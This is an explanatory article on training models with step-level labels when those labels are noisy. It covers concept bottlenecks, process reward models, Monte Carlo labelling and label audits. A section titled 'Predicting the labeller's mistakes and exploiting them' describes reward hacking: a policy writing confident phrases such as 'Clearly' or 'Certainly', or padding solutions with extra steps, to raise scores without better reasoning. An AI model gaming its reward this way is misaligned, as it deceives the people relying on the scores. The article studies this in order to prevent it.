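# Supervising a model's intermediate reasoning when the step labels are unreliable

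## Three ways to supervise intermediate steps, and what a wrong label is

Supervising intermediate reasoning means training a model on the steps it takes to reach an answer as well as on the answer. Training on final answers alone takes fewer resources, but it doesn't distinguish right answers reached by sound reasoning from those reached by luck or bad reasoning. A *step label* is a judgement about one intermediate step, for example that a line of arithmetic is correct or that the bird in a photograph has striped wings. The *labeller* is whatever produces these judgements. It may be a person, a program, a language model acting as judge, or a sampling procedure that continues a partial solution several times and counts how many continuations reach the right answer, which yields a *Monte Carlo label*.

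All of these labellers make mistakes. A model trained on wrong step labels may still learn to reason well, or it may learn to satisfy the labeller instead. The outcome depends on how training uses the labels and what kind of mistakes they contain.

### One problem, labelled three ways

A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and removes 20 pens. How many remain? The solution takes two steps: 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 20 = 76.

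Under *concept supervision*, the model first predicts a short list of named quantities or properties, then computes its answer only from that list. Such a network is called a *concept bottleneck model*. For the pens, the list could hold "pens before removal" and "pens removed", with the step labels 96 and 20, and a second part of the network would compute 76 from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reviving an approach researchers had used a decade earlier to recognise faces and animals. Their networks predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify bird species.

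*Process supervision* applies to reasoning that the model writes out as text. A labeller marks each line of the solution as correct or incorrect. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) reported the first thorough comparison of this method with training on final answers. Its labellers looked for the first line with a major mistake. Every line before it counted as correct, and that line and all later ones counted as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) increased the number of step labels from about ten thousand to 800,000. Its labellers could also mark a step as neutral, and training used the labels only up to the first mistake.

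Whether a step label is wrong depends on which of the two conventions is used. Suppose a solution runs "12 × 8 = 86" and then "86 − 20 = 66". The subtraction is correct, but the rule of Uesato and colleagues labels it "incorrect" because the steps so far contain an error, while the rule of Lightman and colleagues gives it no label. Step labels can also identify errors that an answer checker misses. For example, "12 × 8 = 98" followed by "98 − 20 = 76" contains two errors that cancel, so the final answer is correct.

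Both groups used the labels to train a *process reward model*, or *step scorer*. This is a separate model that reads a solution and estimates the probability that each step is correct.

The remaining method, an *auxiliary loss*, needs no written steps. The model computes 76 within its hidden layers, the layers of numbers between input and output. During training, engineers attach a small readout to one of those layers and train it, together with the network below it, to produce 96. They can discard the readout afterwards. The method goes back to *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014; conference publication 2015), which attached a classifier to each hidden layer of an image network. All the classifiers had the same target as the output layer, so in the pens example every layer would be trained to produce 76. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) gave hidden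 layers at different depths their own intermediate labels. A recent version for language models, *SIM-CoT* (2025), runs the model through a fixed number of hidden steps and trains a decoder to recover the text of each reasoning step from the matching hidden state.

### The shared formula

The three methods share a common form:

total loss = task loss + λ × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_K)

The task loss measures the error in the final answer. Each ℓ measures the disagreement between one intermediate output and its step label, and λ sets how much the steps count. For yes-or-no labels, ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. A wrong label therefore adds the most loss when the model was confidently right. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "12 × 8 = 96 is correct", the loss is 0.105 if the labeller marks the step correct and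 2.303 if the labeller wrongly marks it incorrect.

Koh and colleagues wrote this formula, which they call the joint bottleneck. As λ goes to zero, their model becomes an ordinary network that does not use the concept labels. As λ grows without limit, training approaches a two-stage procedure that fits the concepts first and then the answer. They used λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds, so there is no standard value. Lee and colleagues gave each hidden layer its own weight and switched off a layer's extra loss once that loss fell below a threshold. They did this to keep the final answer as the real goal, but it would also limit how long a bad label can affect training.

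Process supervision fits the formula less closely. A step scorer trains on the step losses alone, with no task loss. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss for such scorers in this form. The scorer can then help to train another model, the *policy*, which writes the solutions. Here rewards replace the losses, and the policy maximises the reward for the final answer plus λ times the sum of the step rewards. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for a step is the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gives to the step being correct.

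### Two differences in structure

One difference is whether the model must compute its answer from the supervised step, as a concept bottleneck model must. If someone changes its predicted 96 to 86, a bottleneck network that has learned to subtract will answer 66 instead of 76. With an auxiliary loss, the same edit to the readout leaves the answer at 76, because the network doesn't compute its answer from the readout. Koh and colleagues make this point too. The labels can still make such a network more accurate, so better accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the supervised steps. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the network with an auxiliary loss misclassified 16.2% of images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 19.9% for the joint bottleneck.

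Written reasoning falls in between. The policy produces its last line from both the problem statement and the earlier lines. If someone changes "96" to "86" in the text, the policy may carry the error forward, or it may ignore the altered line and go back to the 12 and the 8. Koh and colleagues describe the same arrangement for concepts and call the direct route from input to answer a side channel.

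Even a bottleneck can leak information, because most such models pass on a graded value for each concept rather than a yes or no, and that value can carry other information about the input. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the answer part of the network can come to depend on this leaked information. For example, a model could predict 96.3 pens, where the 96 matches the concept label and the 0.3 encodes something else about the problem. Two remedies are to train the concept and answer parts of the network separately and to force the concept values to be binary.

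The other difference is whether the label is a target to predict or a reward to maximise. A target belongs to a fixed example. When the concept predictor learns to output 96 for the pen problem, its output doesn't change the problem or the label. The same holds for an auxiliary readout, and for a step scorer, which learns to reproduce verdicts on existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained a step scorer but deliberately did not train the model that writes the solutions.

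When step labels serve as a reward, the model being trained determines which steps get labelled. In a simple example from Uesato and colleagues, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step, the scorer picked the one it rated highest, and the solution continued from there. The policy then trained on the resulting solutions. If one of the 96 candidates is wrong in a way that the scorer overrates, this procedure will tend to select it and train the policy to produce it.

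### Random and systematic label error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors for programs that check final answers, and the definition carries over to steps. An error is *random* if, once the true verdict is fixed, it does not depend on the problem or on what the model wrote, and *systematic* if it depends on either. For example, a labeller who reaches the right verdict but accidentally writes down the opposite one time in five makes random errors, while one who mislabels every step that uses unfamiliar notation makes systematic errors.

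Random error has a simple effect. Among steps that look alike to the model, let a fraction p be truly correct, and let the labeller flip each label with probability η. A label reads "correct" in two cases: the step is correct and the label survives, which has probability (1 − η)p, or the step is wrong and the label flips, which has probability η(1 − p). The sum is

η + (1 − 2η)p

which van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, take as the starting point for their analysis. With η = 0.2, a step whose true probability is 0.9 appears as 0.74, and a step at 0.6 appears as 0.56. The better step still ranks higher and both remain above one half, but the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.18. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, telling these steps apart with the same confidence now takes about 3.7 times as many labels. Random error is in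 this sense a cost that more data can pay. At η = 0.5 the gap vanishes, and beyond that the order reverses.

Van Rooyen and colleagues show that this reassurance holds if the model is flexible enough to fit the noisy probabilities. But they also cite a proof that, on some data, any non-zero rate of flipping can reduce simple linear models with the most common loss functions to guessing.

Real labellers also seldom err equally in both directions. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the more general version, with separate rates for accepting wrong work and rejecting right work. As long as the two rates sum to less than one, steps keep their order by probability of being right, but the line dividing likely right from likely wrong moves. If a labeller accepts 40% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of right ones, a step with a 0.3 probability of being right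 appears to have a probability of 0.55, and a scorer with a threshold of one half will accept it. Xie and colleagues found that Monte Carlo labels also err in both directions.

A labeller who accepts any confidently phrased step will label "Clearly, 12 × 8 = 86" as correct every time, so the step's estimated probability of being correct is 1 when the true probability is 0. More labels from the same labeller won't fix this, because they only give a more precise estimate of whether that labeller would approve the step. The labeller's overall error rate can still be low. If only one step in fifty is both wrong and confidently phrased, the labeller errs on 2% of steps, a tenth of the rate in the random example. This labeller is still more dangerous than the random one if a policy can learn to write confidently.

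People have a milder form of this weakness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, without showing the instruction to paid annotators. They then compared the annotators' error reports with the researchers' own careful checks. The annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. The study tested whole answers rather than single steps, and it found a bias in judgement that was far from automatic acceptance. The bias still matters because a model can learn to write assertively.

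Some systematic errors preserve the order of the steps. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves this for a broad class of errors whose rate varies from example to example. A labeller who errs mostly on borderline cases, for instance, can leave the order intact. If steps at 0.6 suffer 30% flips and steps at 0.9 only 10%, they appear as 0.54 and 0.82. The confident-phrasing labeller's errors follow a feature unrelated to correctness, so they can lift a bad step above a good one.

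### Predicting the labeller's mistakes and exploiting them

Researchers often use the word "gaming" for two failures that need different remedies.

A model can learn to *predict* the labeller's mistakes. A step scorer trained on the confident-phrasing labels will give a high score to "Clearly, 12 × 8 = 86". This score fits the training labels and involves no exploitation. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current step scorers often rate plausible but incorrect steps highly. It traces this partly to training data in which "correct" labels can outnumber "incorrect" ones, because even failed solutions contain many sound steps before the first decisive error.

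A policy can also *produce* steps that exploit those mistakes. For example, it writes "Clearly" more often because the word raises the score, while its arithmetic gets no better. Only this is *gaming the labeller*, also called reward hacking. It requires using the label as a reward, or at least selecting among the model's outputs by score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy can learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

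The two failures are connected, since a policy can exploit a bias that the scorer has learned from a labeller. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one, which is true when the labeller's errors are independent at every step. A step scorer, however, is trained once on a finite set of labels and then stays fixed. It will repeat any random errors it has memorised from those labels whenever it scores the same text, so a policy could in principle learn to trigger them.

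*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) formally defines reward hacking using a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and a proxy reward, which they can compute. The pair is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another would raise the average proxy reward but lower the average true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot just picks a set of rooms to clean, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen.

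Suppose one policy writes hesitantly and gets 90% of its steps right, while another writes confidently and gets 50% right. A labeller who accepts every confident step and judges the rest accurately gives the hesitant policy an average of 0.9 and the confident one 1.0. The labels rank the less accurate policy higher, so the true and labelled rewards are a hackable pair under this definition. If a labeller instead flips each label at random with probability η below one half, a policy's average label is η + (1 − 2η) times its true average. This rises with the true average, so the labels rank all policies in the correct order.

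This holds only if the reward is an average or the number of steps is fixed. Suppose each step labelled correct adds one point and η = 0.2. A correct two-step solution earns 1.6 points on average, while a solution with one correct step and five wrong ones earns 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8. Summing the scores therefore lets a model exploit otherwise harmless label noise by padding its solutions with extra steps.

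The definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect step scorer is therefore hackable under this definition. But a pair counts as hackable if a bad exchange exists, even if training never reaches it. Training did reach one in a controlled test by Egashira and colleagues, where a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" left a model stuck at a lower accuracy, whereas moderate random flips only slowed its training.

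## Measuring how often step labels are wrong

How much a policy can gain from a labeller's mistakes depends on how common they are and whether they follow a pattern. Researchers have measured both for people, language-model judges and Monte Carlo sampling, but their figures are hard to compare. Some are for single steps, others are for whole solutions, and many show only how often two labellers agree.

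### People

PRM800K is Lightman and colleagues' set of 800,000 step labels. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to verify and moved towards the answer. They marked it neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise. A true statement could therefore be marked negative if it was hard to check. Labellers knew the final answer but had no worked solution. To join the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 similar questions into each round of work and dropped labellers whose work fell too far in quality.

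The 75% was a minimum for entry, so typical labellers may have done much better. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%, but cites only an online discussion of the dataset. It also compares that figure with one for whole solutions, so the 80% probably doesn't mean that one step label in five is wrong. The solutions were also harder to label than average, because Lightman and colleagues mostly chose ones with wrong answers that their current step scorer had rated highly, and these are the most likely to contain convincing mistakes.

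Uesato and colleagues gave 20% of their solutions to more than one labeller. They discarded the work of labellers who often disagreed with the others, along with problems that labellers had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about a fifth of their data, even though the problems were grade-school mathematics and the labellers had a worked solution to refer to.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger test of agreement. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions, and they could see reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution, and the researchers added a fourth and fifth if needed until three gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school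 solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty solutions to the hardest Olympiad problems. Both figures exclude the discarded solutions, so agreement among the first three experts was lower across all the solutions they judged.

The discard rate depends heavily on the agreement rule. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, required only a majority of three annotators to agree after a round of cross-checking, and discarded about 15%.

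People agree much more often on whether a solution contains a mistake than on where the mistake is. In a pilot reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators independently read 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. If two equally skilled annotators work independently and rarely pick the same wrong step, 43% agreement means that each is right about 66% of the time, since 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.43. The pilot was small, and some of the disagreement was about the rules. The annotators argued most over exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then abandons it.

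These results suggest that human errors are partly systematic, because they become more common as problems get harder.

### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads the problem and a numbered solution, often with the reference answer, and identifies the first wrong step. Zeng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to label 84,098 solutions in subjects from law to biology. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had judged correct and 70% of those in which it had found an error, or about 75% overall.

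Agreement depended heavily on the judge's prompt. When Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions of good and bad steps and the reference answer from it, the two agreement rates fell to 7% and 62%. They removed both at once, so the test doesn't show which removal lowered agreement.

Reference answers can also make a judge look better at checking reasoning than it is. In their main experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI systems. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of faultless solutions passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the reference answer, the judges averaged 0.637 and named the exact first wrong step in 26% of faulty solutions. When the researchers supplied the answer and told the judges it was correct, these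 figures rose to 0.796 and 38%.

Most of the gain came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share of errors the judges caught rose by 30 percentage points. On another 24 solutions, which reached the right answer despite a faulty step, the share fell by about 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. A judge that has the answer can flag a solution by comparing its last line with that answer, without finding the mistake.

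The researchers then kept the solutions fixed and gave seven of the judges false reference answers. When the reference matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the share of faulty solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no reference had located the first error exactly. Given the false reference, the judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases. The strongest judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, went from flagging 83% of these faulty solutions to 19%.

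Wrong reference answers also led the judges to report errors that didn't exist. When the reference contradicted an error-free solution, the share of these solutions that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new cases, they blamed a step inside the reasoning, so the resulting step label would look like any other. Wrong references occur in practice. Of 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 came with an answer that was incorrect or physically flawed.

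Acceptable overall agreement can hide unreliable labels on one type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model that searches for documents before answering, using step labels from the open model QwQ-32B. The research team labelled 50 of the trained model's runs by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. They also compared QwQ-32B's labels with a frontier model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, and the labeller had to decide whether each one gave "new useful information", which is partly subjective.

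### Monte Carlo sampling

A Monte Carlo labeller doesn't judge the step itself, only the final answers of K continuations sampled from it. Let r be 1 for a continuation that reaches the right answer and 0 for one that doesn't. Xie and colleagues give the two usual ways to turn these results into a label:

soft label = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

hard label = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1, meaning "correct", if at least one succeeds. If three of K = 8 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

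Both can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a solution to the earlier pen problem contains the line "12 × 8 = 86". A continuation may recheck the product, get 96 and finish with the right answer, 76. The hard rule then marks the faulty line as correct, which is a false positive. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) identifies such repairs as a weakness of the hard rule. A false negative occurs when a step is correct but the problem is so difficult that every continuation makes a later mistake.

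If each continuation has probability q of succeeding, the hard rule marks the step correct with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K

If continuations from a wrong step still succeed 10% of the time, the rule with K = 8 marks the step correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If continuations from a correct step on a hard problem also succeed 10% of the time, the rule marks that step wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The rule treats the two steps identically because it uses only the success of their continuations.

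More samples don't solve this. The table gives the probability that the hard rule marks a step correct.

| Success rate of one continuation | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

As K grows, the rule rejects fewer correct steps on hard problems but accepts more wrong steps that a continuation occasionally repairs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 3.17 million steps of reasoning about images, which the dataset's creators had labelled by the hard rule with K = 16. Only 3.57% were labelled "incorrect". Li and colleagues argue that many steps with very few successful continuations are wrong but labelled as correct.

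A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of grade-school solutions that had the right final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions to the hardest Olympiad problems. So on hard problems, a right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning before it was sound.

Soft labels distinguish one success in eight from eight in eight, but as K grows they approach q, the chance of eventually succeeding, rather than the probability that the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the trouble with Monte Carlo labels to this difference. Soft labels can therefore rank a wrong step above a correct one. For example, an arithmetic slip in an easy problem may have a q of 0.9 because the model nearly always corrects it, while a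 correct opening to an Olympiad problem may have a q of 0.1.

One response is to compare success rates within the same problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework* divides the rate after a step by the rate at the start. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, instead compares each step with the one before and accepts it if the ratio is at least 0.9. With K = 8, losing one success lowers the ratio to 0.875 or less, so any drop leads to rejection. Comparing rates this way reduces the influence of problem difficulty but makes the label more sensitive to chance. Suppose a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 50%, and each estimate uses eight fresh continuations. The second count will be lower than the first about 40% of the time, and the rule will then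 reject the step.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K, using seven Qwen models to write the continuations. The hard labels' accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, where chance is 50%. Larger models did not reliably produce more accurate labels. Two mathematics models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both reached 66.5%, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%. Among the general models, going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy by about two percentage points. A stronger model completes more of the correct solutions, but it also reaches the right answer from more of the faulty ones.

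Mistakes in the human labels could explain a little of this gap. If 10% of the human labels were wrong, independently of the Monte Carlo errors, a measured accuracy of 66.5% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 71%.

Judges and Monte Carlo sampling also disagree. Zhang and colleagues applied both to the same 860,000 solutions, and they agreed on the location of the error for only about 40%, so at least one must have been wrong on each of the rest.

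### Labels that come too early or too late

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked at where these errors fall. They applied the hard rule, with eight continuations per step, to the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench and compared the first step it marked wrong with the one the experts had marked. They did this with four fairly small models from the Qwen and Llama families. To measure each model's success rate on each question, they also had it answer the question 16 times from scratch.

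A label comes *too early* if it places the first error before the real one, or marks an error in a solution that has none. These labels were concentrated on questions the model rarely solved. The formula for the hard rule may explain why. Suppose a solution begins with five correct steps, and continuations from each succeed 20% of the time. The rule wrongly rejects each step with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so it has about a 60% chance of rejecting at least one of the five. If continuations succeed half the time, that chance falls to about 2%.

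A label comes *too late* if it places the first error after the real one or misses it altogether. For the stronger mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these labels were concentrated on questions it usually solved. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to recover from its first error, which means the label turns negative only after several errors have accumulated. For Llama-3.1-8B, late labels were spread more evenly across easy and hard questions.

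Overall, questions that a model usually solved still had the smallest share of wrong labels. When the model found no error in a solution to one of these questions, it was more often right than on other questions. When it misplaced an error in one, it usually marked a step shortly after the true one. Ding and colleagues use these patterns to adjust the labels before training a step scorer.

These errors are systematic in the sense defined earlier, because they depend on the problem and on what the step contains. A step scorer trained on such labels can learn that correct steps in difficult-looking problems tend to be labeled "incorrect" and that easily repaired slips tend to be labeled "correct". Only part of the error is random. For example, a step with a 10% success rate may get different labels in two runs by chance. A larger K reduces that variation, but it doesn't change which mistakes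 the model can repair or which problems it can't solve.

### Auditing a set of labels

The direct way to find an error rate is to draw a random sample of labels and have careful people judge the same steps again. If they find 60 errors in 400 steps, the estimated error rate is 15%. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 11.5% and 18.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The same calculation works for concept labels such as "has striped wings".

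In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation*, people checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, an error rate of 10.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points. Zeng and colleagues hand-checked a smaller sample of 30 solutions that the judge had passed and 60 that it had faulted. Agreement with the judge was 83% for the passed solutions and 70% for the faulted ones, with margins of about 13 and 12 points, so the difference may be chance.

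The formula assumes that the checked steps are independent, but steps from the same solution usually aren't. Suppose the 400 steps come from 50 solutions with eight steps each, and errors within a solution have a correlation of 0.2. The margin then grows from 3.5 to about 5.4 points. Sampling one step from each of 400 solutions avoids this, though the checkers have more to read.

Checkers also make mistakes, and may accept a label too easily if they can see it. When Yeadon and colleagues settled disputes between physicists and language models, they hid which side had proposed each label. An audit can similarly hide the existing label from checkers. It can also give some steps to two checkers to estimate how often checkers are wrong.

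A single error rate can still mislead when most steps are correct. Suppose a labeller marks 900 of 1,000 steps correct and 100 incorrect, and an audit finds that 10% of the "correct" labels and 30% of the "incorrect" ones are wrong. That makes 90 + 30 = 120 labelling errors, or 12%. But the labeller accepted 90 wrong steps and rejected only 70, so it missed 56% of the 160 wrong steps. To measure this well, an audit needs to sample the two kinds of label separately. In the collection that Li and colleagues studied, a random sample of 400 steps would contain only about 14 labelled "incorrect".

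The same sample can help distinguish random from systematic error. Suppose the 400 steps include 200 from easy problems and 200 from hard ones, and the 60 errors split into 10 and 50. The error rates are then 5% and 25%, and the gap of 20 points is far larger than its margin of about 7 points. The labeller's errors therefore depend on difficulty, which the overall rate of 15% does not show. Checkers can make similar comparisons for a step's position, its length or how confidently it is phrased, but they will find only the patterns they think to look for.

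Small error rates per step also add up over a solution. If each label has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten labels in a ten-step solution are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At the 15% error rate in the example, only about 20% of ten-step solutions would have entirely correct labels. Systematic errors tend to cluster, so more solutions have entirely correct labels, but the others have several wrong ones.

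For the same reason, error rates for steps and for solutions aren't interchangeable. The solutions that Zeng and colleagues labelled had 5.8 labelled steps on average. If errors were independent across steps, getting 75% of solutions entirely right would correspond to getting about 95% of individual steps right.

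## Deciding between step labels and answer labels

An *answer label* records only whether a solution's final answer is right. In mathematics, a program can produce one by comparing the answer with a reference. Step labels cost more, so they are worth collecting only if they provide something answer labels don't.

### What step labels can add

One benefit of step labels is credit assignment, which means working out which steps made a solution succeed or fail. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the answer label doesn't show where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard problems, where nearly every sampled solution fails and another "wrong" label adds little information.

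Information theory can roughly estimate how much more information step labels provide than answer labels. If 90% of solutions to a problem fail, an answer label carries about 0.47 bits on average. If the first mistake is equally likely to fall in any of ten steps, its location adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for each failed solution. It adds nothing for a solution with no mistakes.

The other benefit of step labels is that they can catch bad reasoning behind a right answer. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that was asked how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get 12. An answer label rewards the whole solution, including the false statement, because 12 is correct.

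### The founding comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For the answer-based method, they sampled solutions, kept those with right answers, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For the process-based method, they trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. Each model then produced 96 solutions per test problem, and the most common answer was used as its final answer. The answer-based model got 23.5% of problems wrong and the process-based model 22.3%, although the answer-based method needed only one to four tokens of human-written text per question and the process-based method needed hundreds.

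The models differed more in their reasoning. Human checkers read 200 solutions with correct answers from each model and found a wrong step in 19.8% of the answer-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the other model's. These figures are averages over checkers who often disagreed. The rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if only mistakes that both checkers found are counted, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if mistakes that either checker found are counted.

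This comparison tests imitation of human solutions, not training on step labels. A closer test keeps the imitation-trained model fixed and changes only how the system picks among the model's 96 solutions.

| Method of picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Scorer trained on answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

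Either scorer helps a lot, but the step labels add little. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two of the 200 solutions. The step scorer also started from the answer-trained scorer's weights, so it had already benefited from answer labels.

The answer-trained scorer learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

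Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and built their scorers from GPT-4. They compared scorers by *best-of-N*, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one the scorer rates highest. With 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, the scorer trained on their 800,000 human step labels picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems. The figure was 72.4% for a scorer trained on answer labels and 69.6% for majority voting.

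The two scorers were trained on different solutions, and the answer-trained one had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every scorer trained on the same solutions. In place of human labellers, the large step scorer supplied step labels for one series of small scorers and whole-solution labels for another, while a third series used ordinary answer checks. Step labels gave the best results at every data size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large scorer came second, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the large scorer handling right answers with bad reasoning better than answer checks do. Some of the advantage of step labels over answer checks therefore came from avoiding misgraded solutions, and the rest came from locating the mistake.

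The labeller in this experiment was a model that made mistakes, yet its step labels were more useful than answer checks. This is direct evidence that imperfect step labels can be worth having. However, nobody measured how many of the labels were wrong, and the test measured only whether final answers were right, not whether the reasoning was sound.

Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to the number of step labels. In their data, a few step labels gave results similar to those from many answer labels, which matches the earlier study's finding from about ten thousand step labels. Step labels gave better results only as their number grew.

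Later work mostly tried to avoid paying people to label steps. One method was Monte Carlo sampling. *AutoPSV* (2024) instead trains a scorer on answer labels, applies it after every step, and marks the first error where the score falls by more than a set proportion. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a range of such methods and reports evidence that reinforcement learning can by itself give a model some ability to judge steps. This work raised the question of whether anyone needs separate step labels.

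### A theorem about answer labels

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether learning from answer labels is inherently harder than learning from step labels. They consider a fixed collection of solutions sampled from one policy. Each step has a true reward, and the label on a whole solution is the sum of its step rewards. The learner has only these sums and a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

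They also assume *coverage*, meaning that the collection contains the steps a better policy would take. Suppose the new policy makes each of ten choices twice as often as the old one, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. It then produces the whole solution made up of those choices 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often, but each individual step only twice as often. Good coverage is therefore much harder to achieve for whole solutions than for steps, and researchers had expected answer labels to need coverage of whole solutions.

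Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of steps is enough. Their method picks the candidate reward function whose sums best fit the labels, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With high probability, the error in the estimated average reward of a policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of labelled solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any single step more often than the old policy did, so it would be 2 in the example. Answer labels may still need more data than step labels, but the extra factor grows only as a power of H. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many labelled solutions.

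The guarantee covers a policy's average total reward, and the individual step rewards can still be wrong. If the fitted function overrates every first step by 0.3 and underrates every second step by 0.3, the errors cancel in the total and the mistake can't be detected from the labels. This matters when the aim is sound reasoning. An answer check fits the theorem if the true reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for everything before it. The theorem then concerns getting right answers, and the face-mask solution earns full marks. If the designers want every step to be sound, the label on a solution would have to be the number of sound steps, which an answer check doesn't measure.

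The coverage assumption is also harder to satisfy for written reasoning. When a model writes token by token, its state at each point includes everything it has written so far. Jia and colleagues note that covering the steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. The comparison between step labels and answer labels still holds, but the bound may be too loose to be useful in practice for either.

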